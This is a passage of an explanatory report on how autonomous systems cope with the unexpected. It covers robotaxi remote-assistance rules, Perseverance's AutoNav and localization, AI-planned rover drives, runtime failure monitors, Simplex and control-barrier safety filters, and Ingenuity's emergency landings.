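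### What the new rules require

After the blackout, Cummings argued that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes standards that a federal lawmaker proposed in July 2026 to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders. Such standards would address one result of slow remote help, but not necessarily the staffing behind it.

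California went further in April 2026, when it adopted rules that require companies to train remote assistants and certify them for their tasks. The assistants need a valid driving licence, and the California State Assembly confirmed with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that a foreign licence counts. Assistants must also be able to immobilize a car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from first responders.

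Since July 1, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the car's situation. The 53-minute wait during the blackout was more than 100 times as long. Officials can also declare an area off limits to driverless cars. A company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). This could keep cars away from a fire without each one having to request instructions, although a car stuck in a jam may be unable to leave.

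The 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency officials, not to requests from cars, so a company could meet it while hundreds of its cars waited at dark signals. California's new reports on immobilized vehicles must include how long a car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, but they cover only cars that someone had to retrieve or drive away. Fewer than 70 of the 1,593 stops during the blackout would fit that description.

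## How does a Mars rover cope when Earth cannot intervene?

A stopped Waymo car usually gets a response to its request for help within seconds, but the Perseverance rover usually has to wait until the next Martian day. The rover's operators therefore do most of their work before a drive. They decide where the rover should go, mark ground it must avoid and set limits at which it must stop. The rover then drives on its own, and the operators learn the results afterwards.

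### One sol's driving

Planners at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the mission, use images from the rover and from orbit to sketch a route as a series of waypoints. The waypoints are usually no more than 100 metres apart, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The planners also have to draw keep-out zones by hand around hazards such as sand, because AutoNav, the rover's self-driving system, detects large rocks and steep slopes but not sand, according to NASA's *First Multiple-Sol Drive*.

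The planners check the commands in a simulation and send them to Mars. After the drive, the rover sends back a panorama, which specialists match with orbital images to find exactly where it stopped. Then the planning starts again. One plan can cover several sols, so the rover can keep driving over a weekend or holiday. Near the end of its first year on Mars, Perseverance drove about 510 metres over three sols without any new instructions.

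Operators don't have to fix the exact time of each activity, because since October 2023 software on Perseverance called Simple Planner has scheduled activities within constraints that they set. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) describes how this helped on sol 1250, when part of the robotic arm took nearly 30 minutes longer to warm up than models or experience suggested. Under the older system, the arm activity would have started on schedule and failed. Simple Planner waited, and both the arm activity and a later drive went ahead. The instructions covered a delay that nobody had foreseen because they included the condition for starting, not just a time.

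Software can choose some of the scientific targets too. A program called AEGIS searches the rover's images for rocks that match criteria set by scientists and points an instrument at them. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of target selection as a way to gather data opportunistically. The task suits software because a poor choice usually wastes only a measurement.

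### How AutoNav chooses a path

Perseverance's version of AutoNav uses the ENav planner and its safety check, ACE. As Abcouwer and colleagues describe it, the planner repeats the following cycle about once per metre:

1. A pair of cameras photographs the ground. The software compares the two images to calculate how far away each point is.
2. It adds these points to a height map, a grid of squares around the rover, each with an average height.
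3. It gives each area a cost, based on its slope, its roughness and the time needed to cross it. Extreme slopes and keep-out zones have an infinite cost. Ground that the cameras haven't covered yet costs more than flat ground, but the rover can still head towards it.
4. It generates 1,694 candidate paths, which reach about 6 metres ahead. Each combines one of 14 initial turns (including no turn) with one of 11 arcs and then another of 11 arcs, and 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694.
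5. It ranks the paths by their own cost plus the estimated cost of getting from the end of each path to the goal.
6. Starting with the cheapest path, ACE checks whether the rover could drive it safely in the worst case. ENav continues until it has checked enough paths, then picks the cheapest one that passed.
7. The rover drives the first metre of that path, or makes the first 30 degrees of a turn, and the cycle starts again.

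The sixth step is the most important for safety, because ACE accounts for the highest and lowest position each wheel could take. Suppose, with invented heights, that the rover's belly is 60 centimetres above the ground under its wheels, and a 35-centimetre rock lies between them. The clearance would be 25 centimetres on level ground, but it could be only 15 if each wheel might drop into a hollow 10 centimetres deep. The rover's minimum clearance is now 20 centimetres, so ACE would reject the path.

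Each ACE evaluation takes 10 to 20 milliseconds on the rover's slow processor, and evaluating every candidate path would take more than three minutes. The rover ranks the paths first, so ACE usually has to check only a few. The rover also calculates its next move while still driving the last one, and stops only if the calculation isn't finished in time. The older AutoNav on Spirit and Opportunity performed the same general steps one after another, according to *Neural Radiance Maps for Extraterrestrial Navigation and Path Planning* (2026).

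Like the sonar robot's method, these hand-written steps need no list of obstacles, because a boulder of any shape changes the height map. In June 2023, Perseverance entered Snowdrift Peak, a boulder field about half a kilometre wide. Tyler Del Sesto, a lead route planner, called it much denser than anything the rover had encountered before. *NASA's Perseverance rover sets record for longest Mars drive on autopilot* reports that AutoNav steered around rocks that did not show up in the orbital images. According to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*, the crossing took about a third of the time other NASA rovers would have needed.

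Still, the boulders were only a harder version of the problem AutoNav's designers set out to solve, and that problem is easier on Mars than in a city. As IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) points out, almost nothing on Mars moves, so a rock will still be where the height map shows it when the rover arrives.

### How much of the driving is autonomous

*Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, puts Perseverance's total commanded driving at more than 42.3 kilometres by December 11, 2025. NASA put the distance actually travelled at almost 40 kilometres that month. Wheel slip presumably explains at least part of the difference. The rover's longest drive in one sol, on June 19, 2025, covered 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes. AutoNav chose the route for 403 of those metres.

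On October 11, 2026, Perseverance broke the record for distance driven on another world (NASA, 2026). *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (collectSPACE, 2026) gives its total as 45.22 kilometres, just ahead of Opportunity's 45.16. The original mission called for no more than about 20 kilometres.

Maimone and colleagues write that over 90% of the driving was autonomous, but their own table puts only 75% in the mode where the rover avoids obstacles by itself. The earlier paper by Verma and colleagues explains the difference, with figures up to September 2024:

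| Driving mode | What the rover does | Share of distance | Counted as autonomous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full avoidance | Finds its own way around hazards | 75.1% | Yes |
| Guarded | Follows a path from Earth but stops before a hazard | 0.6% | Yes |
| Unguarded, with mapping | Follows a path from Earth and maps the terrain, but does not use the map to judge safety | 15.3% | Yes |
| Unguarded, without mapping | Follows a path from Earth | 9.2% | No |

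The shares add up to slightly more than 100% in the original too. The three modes the team counts as autonomous make up 91% of the driving. In about a sixth of that driving, however, the rover followed a path drawn by people and would not have used its map to avoid a rock. 75% is therefore the more useful figure for judging how well a rover copes without Earth.

Even 75% is far more than earlier rovers managed. Curiosity drove about 6% of its distance autonomously, according to IEEE Spectrum, and collectSPACE gives about 5% for Spirit and Opportunity. Opportunity's longest autonomous drive in one sol was 109 metres. These rovers had to stop and calculate before each short move, which made autonomous driving much slower. Perseverance has a second computer for processing images, and its full avoidance mode averaged 93 metres an hour, compared with 82 for unguarded driving. Its operators therefore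 seldom have to choose between autonomy and speed.

Perseverance passed Curiosity's total driving distance in May 2025, after about a third as many sols on Mars. Better autonomy explains only part of this, since Perseverance's mission plan also allows long drives between sampling sites.

### When the limits were too cautious

In March 2024, Perseverance reached an area with more rocks and steeper slopes, and AutoNav could not find a path that met its limits. One limit was a maximum tilt of 16 degrees, which engineers had based on a test rover's worst performance in pure sand. That limit had allowed nearly all the driving on the crater floor during the first three years, but now AutoNav rejected routes that the rover might well have driven safely.

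For two months, people planned each drive only as far as they could see safe ground in the rover's images. These drives averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 metres for the mission's AutoNav drives. The rover was not in danger, because it stopped when it found no path. But it could not determine whether the ground was too dangerous or the limit too strict.

Engineers on Earth could investigate that. They reviewed the design, reduced the clearance the planner required under the rover from 25 to 20 centimetres and raised the planner's tilt limit to 20 degrees. In August, after thousands of simulated drives, they raised the tilt limit again, to 24 degrees, for the climb towards the crater rim. These changes made the planner less cautious, but the engineers kept a separate rule as the final safeguard. The rover's software checks the measured tilt eight times a second and stops the rover if it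 exceeds 25 degrees.

Verma and colleagues conclude from such repairs that adjustable settings are useful on a mission of exploration, because they let engineers respond to surprises in days instead of the months that new software can take. These settings also add to the testing needed before launch, which is why software developers often try to keep the number of possible behaviours small. Designers still have to guess which limits someone may later want to change, though they need not foresee the particular surprise.

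### Ground that looked safe

In September and October 2024, the climb to the crater rim also took Perseverance up a hill called Summerland Trail. (Maimone and colleagues give the year as 2025, but their sol numbers correspond to 2024.) The slope was initially 15 to 20 degrees, and the ground looked like terrain that both Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before, so the team expected an easy drive. The soil was much looser than it looked, and the wheels got very little grip.

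The rover measures slip with visual odometry. It takes pictures as it drives and tracks features in them to calculate how far it has moved, then compares this with how far its wheels have turned. At 50% slip, wheels that turn far enough to cover 10 metres move the rover only 5. If slip exceeds a limit, the rover stops. On Summerland Trail, many drives ended this way even after operators had raised the limit.

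Route planners noticed rocks sticking out on the northern side of the hill and guessed that the ground there might be less slippery. To reach it, they had the rover drive across the slope, backwards, and both at once. The rover eventually got to the top.

The team also changed how much slip AutoNav expects. ENav uses a table to predict slip from the steepness of the ground. When it predicts more slip, it allows for a larger area where each wheel might end up, so ACE considers a wider range of possible heights. Operators can now choose a table for the next drive that fits the slip the rover has measured nearby.

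These methods have limits. At Midtoya, a later site, slip exceeded 94% on slopes of about 20 degrees, so a metre of wheel movement moved the rover forward less than 6 centimetres. The scientists gave up on that spot. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) proposes supplementing the existing planner with a learned estimate of how easily the rover can cross the ground.

### Ground with nothing to track

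Visual odometry itself can fail when the ground has too few features. Its success rate over the mission was 99.83%, but in late November and early December 2024, Perseverance crossed 75 metres of ground so bland that the software failed 34 times. Those failures made up 42% of the total up to December 2025, although the stretch was less than 0.2% of the distance driven. As with Waymo's closed freeway lanes, the overall average was a poor guide to performance in one unusual place.

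A protective rule stops the drive when visual odometry fails too often, because a rover that cannot measure its progress might keep spinning its wheels and dig itself in. The rule cut short the first two drives on the bland stretch. Following it strictly could have stopped the rover repeatedly on firm ground.

For the third drive, on December 3, the planners replaced this protection with a slip check, which required visual odometry to succeed only once every 20 metres. They chose that distance because, according to the mechanical design specifications, the rover could still free itself after 20 metres of wheel motion without progress. They also knew it had not been sinking into the ground there. Visual odometry kept failing over the first 26 metres, until the rover reached ground with more visible features and the software worked normally again.

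The planners could relax the rule safely because they knew it was meant to keep the rover from getting stuck, and they found another way to do that. The rover had only the rule and a count of failures. Engineers could now program the 20-metre check as an automatic response to bland ground, but they would also need a reliable test for whether the ground is firm, because the same response might be disastrous on soft sand.

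### Knowing where the rover is

Visual odometry also makes small errors that add up over a drive. On a long drive, the rover's estimate of its position can be wrong by up to 35 metres, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026). Keep-out zones are marked on a map, so the rover can't locate them reliably without an accurate estimate of its own position.

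AutoNav allows for this by enlarging the zones as its uncertainty grows. Suppose a safe corridor between two patches of sand is 60 metres wide. When the uncertainty reaches 25 metres, the zone around each patch extends 25 metres into the corridor, leaving only 10 metres open. At 30 metres, the corridor closes and the rover has to stop, even if it is on safe ground. When a rover stopped this way, people on Earth had to work out its position and, in the words of Vandi Verma, the chief engineer for robotic operations, tell it: "You're not lost, you're safe. Keep going." This could take a day or more.

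With Mars Global Localization, the rover can do this check itself. It takes a panorama, converts it into an overhead view and compares that view with an orbital map stored on board. The calculation takes about two minutes and finds the rover's position to within about 25 centimetres. The rover first used the system successfully in regular operations on February 2, 2026, after an autonomous drive of 159 metres. By October, the newest software could also check the position during a drive.

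The program runs on a commercial processor that Perseverance originally used to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. The processor is much faster than the rover's main computers, but some of its memory is faulty. The rover therefore runs the calculation more than once and accepts a position only if two results agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. On February 2, the first attempt failed because of a memory problem, and the next two gave identical results.

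Comparing the results guards against memory errors, but it might not reveal a mistaken match between two similar-looking places, because each run uses the same images. To address that risk, the team tested the method on data from 264 earlier stops, and it found the right position every time. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.1%. The result is strong for similar terrain, but terrain with few landmarks could be harder.

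JPL writes that operators can now command drives of potentially unlimited distance. Uncertainty about the rover's position no longer limits how far it can drive, but the rover still needs an orbital map of the area, and people still have to mark the sand. Glare also limits driving. Mark Maimone, a deputy leader of the robotic operations team, told collectSPACE that the rover parks by mid-afternoon when it is driving towards the Sun.

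### Drives planned with Claude

In December 2025, JPL engineers tested whether Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, could take over some of the route planning on Earth. They gave it data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude studied orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and built a route from ten-metre segments. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, it also criticized and revised its own waypoints and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

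The engineers then ran the commands through their usual simulation, which checked more than 500,000 variables, and reviewed the route themselves. They made only minor changes. Ground-level images, which Claude had not received, showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly than the orbital images did, so the engineers adjusted the route there. Perseverance drove 210 metres on December 8 and 246 metres on December 10.

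These were the first drives on another world to be planned by an AI model, and they show that a general-purpose model can do skilled work that human planners had always done. The engineers estimate that using Claude this way would halve the time it takes to plan a route. But Claude ran on Earth, and the rover still used AutoNav to find its way between the waypoints. The drives show how people could prepare instructions faster, but they don't show how a rover could respond to a surprise when nobody can reach it. A model could help with that only if it ran on the rover or was available during the drive.

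### Who gets a rover out of trouble

Opportunity's worst sand trap shows how much a recovery could depend on Earth. On April 26, 2005, the rover's wheels dug more than 10 centimetres into a sand ripple that the team later named Purgatory Dune. The ripple looked like dozens of others the rover had crossed without trouble, according to Science News' *Opportunity rolls out of Purgatory*. JPL's *Looking Back at 'Purgatory Dune'* (2005) describes more than five weeks of planning, testing and careful driving to get it out. The team began turning the wheels slowly on May 13, and the rover took about three weeks to move the metre it needed to escape.

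The delay did little harm because the rover was stationary and could wait, which gave people on Earth time to experiment before they risked moving it again. An automatic response that simply drove the wheels harder might have made things worse. But time and expertise are not always enough to free a rover, and Opportunity's twin, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

The team used what it had learned to write a new rule. In *A Mars Rover's Great Escape*, Steve Squyres, the mission's lead scientist, said that the team would turn many of the rover's driving safety checks back on. One of the rover's drivers told SpaceRef that Opportunity then stopped about every 5 metres to measure its slip. In October 2005, it set out on a 45-metre drive but stopped after the first 5 metres because it measured 44.5% slip, above the 40% limit. *Opportunity Backs Out Of Potentially Sticky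 Situation* (2005) reports that it drove 5.3 metres back to firmer ground two sols later. The problem delayed the rover by a few sols, compared with more than five weeks the previous time, although the checks made ordinary driving slower.

Perseverance also depends on people for repairs. In early 2024, the team stopped driving for two weeks because the brakes on some steering motors had closed while the motors were still turning too fast, which can damage the motors and brakes. Engineers traced the fault to pairs of brakes sharing a control channel, a change from Curiosity's design. When one motor stalled, its brake could not close until the other motor had stopped. The engineers changed nine settings, and the rover resumed driving. Its software could stop a stalled motor, but finding the cause required knowing how engineers had wired the brakes.

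This division of labour has worked well on Mars. Software on the rover handles thousands of small decisions about rocks and slopes that would take too long to make from Earth. People handle the less frequent problems that require questioning a limit, diagnosing a fault or choosing a different goal. The arrangement also allows for interruptions on Earth. When wildfires closed JPL in January 2025, the team suspended operations for twelve days, then resumed them.

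The arrangement would be harder to use farther from Earth. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* argues that spacecraft in the outer solar system will have to adapt more on their own, because signals take longer, contact is less frequent and engineers know less about what the spacecraft will find. The arrangement also depends on having a safe way to wait. Perseverance can usually stop where it is, but Ingenuity could not stop in mid-air and wait a day for instructions from Earth.

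## How can a robot notice that it is out of its depth, and what can it do then?

Perseverance can wait a day for advice, but something on board must first detect that the rover needs it. A runtime monitor does this by watching the robot during operation and signalling when the robot's inputs or behaviour look unreliable. The robot then switches to a fallback, such as slowing down or stopping. A monitor may miss trouble or raise so many false alarms that the robot gets little done, and a fallback may be more dangerous than carrying on.

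### What a monitor can measure

The simplest monitors check physical limits, such as Perseverance's 25-degree limit on tilt. This limit works whether the rover tilts because of a rock, loose sand or a broken wheel, so nobody has to foresee the cause. But such checks often detect a problem, such as wheel slip, only after it has started.

Engineers can also train several models on the same data and compare their outputs. The models should agree on familiar inputs, because the data pushed them all towards the same answer, but their answers may scatter on an unfamiliar one. Suppose three models direct a robot arm to move 10.0, 10.1 and 9.9 centimetres to the left. If their outputs suddenly change to 4, 10 and 17, something is probably wrong. Agreement is a less reliable sign that all is well, since models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. *Failure Detection for Surgical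 Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) compares a monitor of this kind with other methods.

A robot can also measure how far its current situation is from normal operation. *RC-NF* (2026) does this for robot arms with a normalizing flow, a model that learns how likely different inputs are during normal operation. The monitor checks the robot's movements together with those of the objects it handles, and raises an alarm when the combination is very unlikely. On a real robot, it detects anomalies within 100 milliseconds. If an object has drifted out of place relative to the arm, the alarm can trigger a homing move that corrects the arm's path. If the task no longer matches the plan, the alarm goes to higher-level software.

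A situation can be unusual without being dangerous. A bus painted to look like a fish may resemble nothing in the training data and still drive like any other bus. A dangerous situation can also look familiar, as on Summerland Trail, where the loose soil looked like ground that rovers had crossed before.

These monitors are unlikely to recognize that traffic lights on the back of a truck don't control traffic, because that takes general knowledge. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, have some of that knowledge. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that combines such a model with a simpler check. The check measures how much the robot's planned actions change from one moment to the next, because a failing policy often behaves erratically. It can miss a robot that moves smoothly without making progress,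 so the vision-language model assesses progress from a video of the robot. Engineers can set Sentinel up with only successful runs and a description of the task, without listing possible failures. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) proposes a similar combination for autonomous ships, in which a vision-language model assesses unusual hazards and conventional software handles the rest.

Vision-language models can also be wrong, as GPT-4o was about the stop sign on a billboard, and they tend to be slow. In the surgical study, a monitor inspired by Sentinel processed one video frame per second. A car moving at 11 metres per second travels 11 metres between frames, but only about 1 metre in the 100 milliseconds that RC-NF takes.

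### Setting the threshold for an alarm

Many monitors produce a score that rises as the robot's recent experience looks less normal. In the notation of *Progress Probes P²* (2026), the monitor raises an alarm at the first time t when

s(τₜ) > δ

Here τₜ is everything the robot has observed and done up to time t, s is the score, and δ is the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures, and catches them earlier, but also causes more false alarms.

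To choose the threshold for each task, the researchers in the surgical study recorded the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and used the largest of these scores. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance that the new run exceeds the threshold is therefore 1 in 20, or 5%. This method, called conformal calibration, requires no examples of failure.

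The researchers then tested the monitors on other runs. Each task had 20 successful runs, plus 20 failed runs for each type of failure in simulation or 10 on a real robot. Tests of this size can show whether a monitor is promising but cannot establish that false alarms are rare. A monitor with no false alarms in 20 successful runs could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 14%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

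The 5% also depends on conditions staying the same. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which applies conformal calibration to two-armed robots, warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in the environment weaken the guarantee. This is a problem for a monitor meant to detect unfamiliar conditions. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a monitor could meet it and still miss most failures.

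False alarms can be very common. In the real-world tests in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), one detector raised a false alarm in 60.2% of successful runs. The study excluded this detector from its ranking by speed. Without such exclusions, a detector that raised an alarm at the start of every run could have come first.

### Why most alarms can be false

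Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms if novel situations are rare. Suppose that one decision in 10,000 involves a novel situation, and that a monitor catches 95% of these but also raises an alarm for 1% of ordinary decisions. In a million decisions, the results would be:

| | Novel | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
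| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about 0.9%. The same result follows from Bayes' rule:

P(novel | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0094

Suppose a taxi makes one such decision every ten seconds. It would meet a novel situation about once every 28 hours of driving and have a false alarm about every 17 minutes. If a remote worker spent 30 seconds on each false alarm and never took a break, they could serve only 33 cars, fewer than the 43 Waymo had per worker on duty in February 2026. If all of Waymo's cars were driving with this monitor, false alarms alone would overwhelm the staff on an ordinary day.

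False alarms would delay a rover more, because each question to Earth can take a day to answer. If Perseverance made one decision per metre and waited for Earth after every alarm, it would complete a 130-metre drive without a false alarm only about 27% of the time.

The monitor may still be worth having. It raises about 105 false alarms for every real one, so stopping at each alarm makes sense if a stop in a novel situation prevents, on average, more than 105 times the harm of a needless stop. This could easily be true in a quiet warehouse, where a needless stop wastes a few seconds. It is less likely on a freeway, where another vehicle might hit the stopped car.

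A second monitor can reduce false alarms. If two monitors each had the rates above and their errors were independent, both would raise an alarm for about 90% of novel situations and only 0.01% of ordinary ones. Nearly half of the joint alarms would then be real. But low sun in the camera could cause a false alarm in both, so the real improvement would be smaller. Designers can also keep the first response minor. A car might slow down slightly at the first alarm while a slower, more accurate monitor examines the scene.

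### Handing control to something simpler

The Simplex design can protect a robot without a monitor that recognizes new situations. A complex controller, which may be a learned policy that nobody can fully verify, normally controls the robot. A simple backup controller, which engineers have verified, takes over before the robot reaches a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe. The backup can therefore protect the robot when the complex controller behaves strangely, whether because the situation was missing from its training data or for any other reason.

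*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps military aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. The complex controller in a Simplex design can be a neural network, other complicated software or even a human pilot.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule, which in slightly simplified notation is:

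- If φ(x, u) is in C, carry out u.
- Otherwise, carry out the backup command.

Here x is the robot's current state, u is the complex controller's proposed command, φ(x, u) is the predicted state one step later, and C is the set of safe states. For the switch to work, C must contain only states from which the backup can still keep the robot safe. A car 5 metres from a wall and heading towards it at 15 metres per second hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer brake in time.

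Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a parked truck 25 metres ahead. The backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so from speed v it needs v²/10 metres to stop. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. The learned controller has failed to recognize the truck and commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared.

1. After 0.1 seconds of acceleration, the car would be moving at 15.2 metres per second with 23.49 metres left. It would need 23.10 metres to stop, so the monitor allows the command.
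2. After another 0.1 seconds, the car would be moving at 15.4 metres per second with 21.96 metres left. It would need 23.72 metres, so the monitor rejects the command and the backup brakes.

The car stops about 39 centimetres from the truck. If the monitor had checked the current state instead of the predicted one, it would have allowed the second command, and the car would have hit the truck at about 4 metres per second.

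This protection works only if the monitor has the correct distance to the truck and the brakes perform as expected. The distance sensor must therefore work even when the learned controller fails to recognize the truck. If a wet road reduced braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, the vehicle would hit the truck at about 6.6 metres per second, even if the switch to the backup worked as designed.

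Engineers can allow for wet roads by assuming weaker brakes, but the backup will then take over more often on dry ones. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) address a version of this trade-off for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. The main controller has more freedom when engineers can certify a larger set of states as safe for the backup. Their system has several backup controllers and works out during operation which states are safe for each in the current context. In tests, it kept the robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and it protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

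### Staying inside a boundary

A Simplex switch lets the complex controller do what it likes until the last moment and then takes over completely. A control barrier function can restrict the controller more gradually. It is a number h that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the car and the truck, h can be the distance left over after braking:

h = d − v²/(2b)

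Here d is the distance to the truck, v is the car's speed and b is its braking rate. A system is safe in the sense of *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) if it never leaves the safe set once it starts inside. To ensure this, the controller may only use commands u that satisfy

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In words, the safety margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and it may not shrink at all once it reaches zero. For h to count as a control barrier function, at least one available command must satisfy the condition in every safe state.

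Take the simplest choice, which lets the margin shrink by at most its own size per second. If the car accelerates at a, its distance to the truck shrinks at v and its stopping distance grows at va/b. The condition is then −v − va/b ≥ −h, which gives

a ≤ b(h/v − 1)

At 15 metres per second, with b = 5, the limits are:

| Distance to the truck | Margin h | Highest allowed acceleration |
|---|---|---|
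| 60 m | 37.5 m | 7.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 17.5 m | 0.8 m/s² |
| 30 m | 7.5 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 22.5 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² |

At 60 metres, the limit is probably higher than the car can reach, so it has no effect. At 30 metres, the car must brake at half its full rate, and at 22.5 metres it must brake as hard as it can. Full braking keeps h constant, because the distance to the truck and the stopping distance shrink equally fast. The car therefore always has at least one permitted command.

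The margin has to include the car's speed. If h were only the distance to the truck, ḣ would be −v whatever the controller did, because braking doesn't change the speed instantly, and the condition could then be impossible to meet. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) analyses a car that follows another, and describes safety filters that use such a condition to modify unsafe commands from the main controller. These filters typically choose the permitted command closest to the original.

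*Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) states the guarantee as a theorem. If a controller always satisfies the condition and its commands vary smoothly enough with the robot's state, the robot will not leave the safe set. But the theorem applies to a mathematical model of the robot, and a real robot can still leave the set because of noise or model errors. According to Jäger and colleagues, filters also require continuous optimization during operation and can cause chattering, in which the commands flip rapidly back and forth.

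Simplex and barrier functions can cope with situations nobody foresaw because they limit what the robot may do, whatever the reason. But engineers must be able to express the danger in quantities such as distance, speed or tilt. Writing a barrier function h for passing a police car during a traffic break would be much harder.

### Safe mode and the minimal risk condition

A spacecraft's usual fallback is safe mode, in which it stops its planned work, keeps its power, temperature and communication within limits, and waits for instructions. It usually turns its solar panels towards the Sun and listens for Earth. This one response can cover many kinds of faults, including some that nobody thought of, because a spacecraft coasting between planets can usually wait for days without harm.

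A driverless car has less time and more choices. It is meant to reach a minimal risk condition, and the best one depends on where the car is and what has gone wrong. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle might stop immediately if its forward lidar (a laser distance sensor) is damaged.

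*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that a "minimal risk condition" does not have to carry the lowest possible risk. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) also treats the term as ambiguous. A car blocking an ambulance, as some did in the San Francisco blackout, might therefore meet the definition.

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft UN regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of countries object in the six months from July 30, 2026, according to United Nations (2026). The drafters use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". Proposed guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, expects a car in that condition to be fully stopped with its parking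 brake on, whether in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in a parking spot.

Where a car stops matters a great deal, but the requirements do not specify it. In an April 2026 proposal, SAE International noted that the text did not require manufacturers to report a car that reached the condition but stopped somewhere unsafe (summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). Regulators could therefore miss cases in which the fallback itself caused the problem.

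### When a robot cannot simply stop

A spacecraft arriving at a planet is usually moving too fast for the planet's gravity to capture it, so it has to fire its engine at the right time to enter orbit. If a fault shuts down the engine and the spacecraft waits for instructions, it may fly past the planet before anyone can answer. A landing on Mars takes about seven minutes and cannot be paused. During these manoeuvres, the safest response to many faults is to carry on, perhaps with a spare computer or a backup sensor.

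If engineers discover a problem before such a manoeuvre, they may still have time to change the plan. When the OSIRIS-REx spacecraft reached the asteroid Bennu, the surface was much rockier than expected. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* recounts that the planned laser-based navigation was too risky for touchdown, so the mission switched to an experimental method that used images. The spacecraft could stay near Bennu while engineers prepared the new method, but it could not have waited like that a few metres above the rocks.

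Ingenuity, the small helicopter that travelled to Mars with Perseverance, had an emergency program called LAND_NOW. Travis Brown, Ingenuity's chief engineer, explains in NASA's *The Long Wait* that a helicopter is so unstable that the best response to a fault is almost always to land as soon as possible. The program covered "a few dozen off-nominal scenarios", according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Flies Again After Unscheduled Landing*.

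On Flight 53, in 2023, the Ingenuity helicopter failed to match the timing of its camera images to that of its motion sensors, in a way that engineers had not seen on the 52 earlier flights or in years of ground testing. The software detected the mismatch and triggered LAND_NOW, and Ingenuity landed safely after 74 seconds in the air. Engineers did not need to predict the cause, because landing was a good response to almost any loss of timing.

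But a month before Flight 53, engineers had discovered a potentially fatal flaw in the emergency landing. A software update in October 2022 had allowed Ingenuity to shift its landing spot away from hazards, including during LAND_NOW. Both instructions were sensible, but they could conflict, as in Waymo's school bus fault. The engineers stopped the helicopter from shifting its landing spot in emergencies.

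Landing also required suitable ground. Ingenuity's downward-facing camera tracked features on the surface, and its designers had built this system for flat, pebbly terrain. By late 2023, the helicopter was flying over steep, smooth ripples of sand:

- **Flight 70, December 22, 2023:** The camera system struggled to track the smooth ground, and the landing was rough.
- **Flight 71:** The same difficulty triggered an emergency landing. Ingenuity touched down at about 2.5 metres per second sideways, five times its design limit, but it did not appear to be damaged, according to SpaceNews.
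- **Flight 72, January 18, 2024:** The team planned a short vertical hop to check the helicopter and find out where it was. It climbed 12 metres, hovered and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, it could not find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, it was on the ground with severe rotor damage, and it never flew again.

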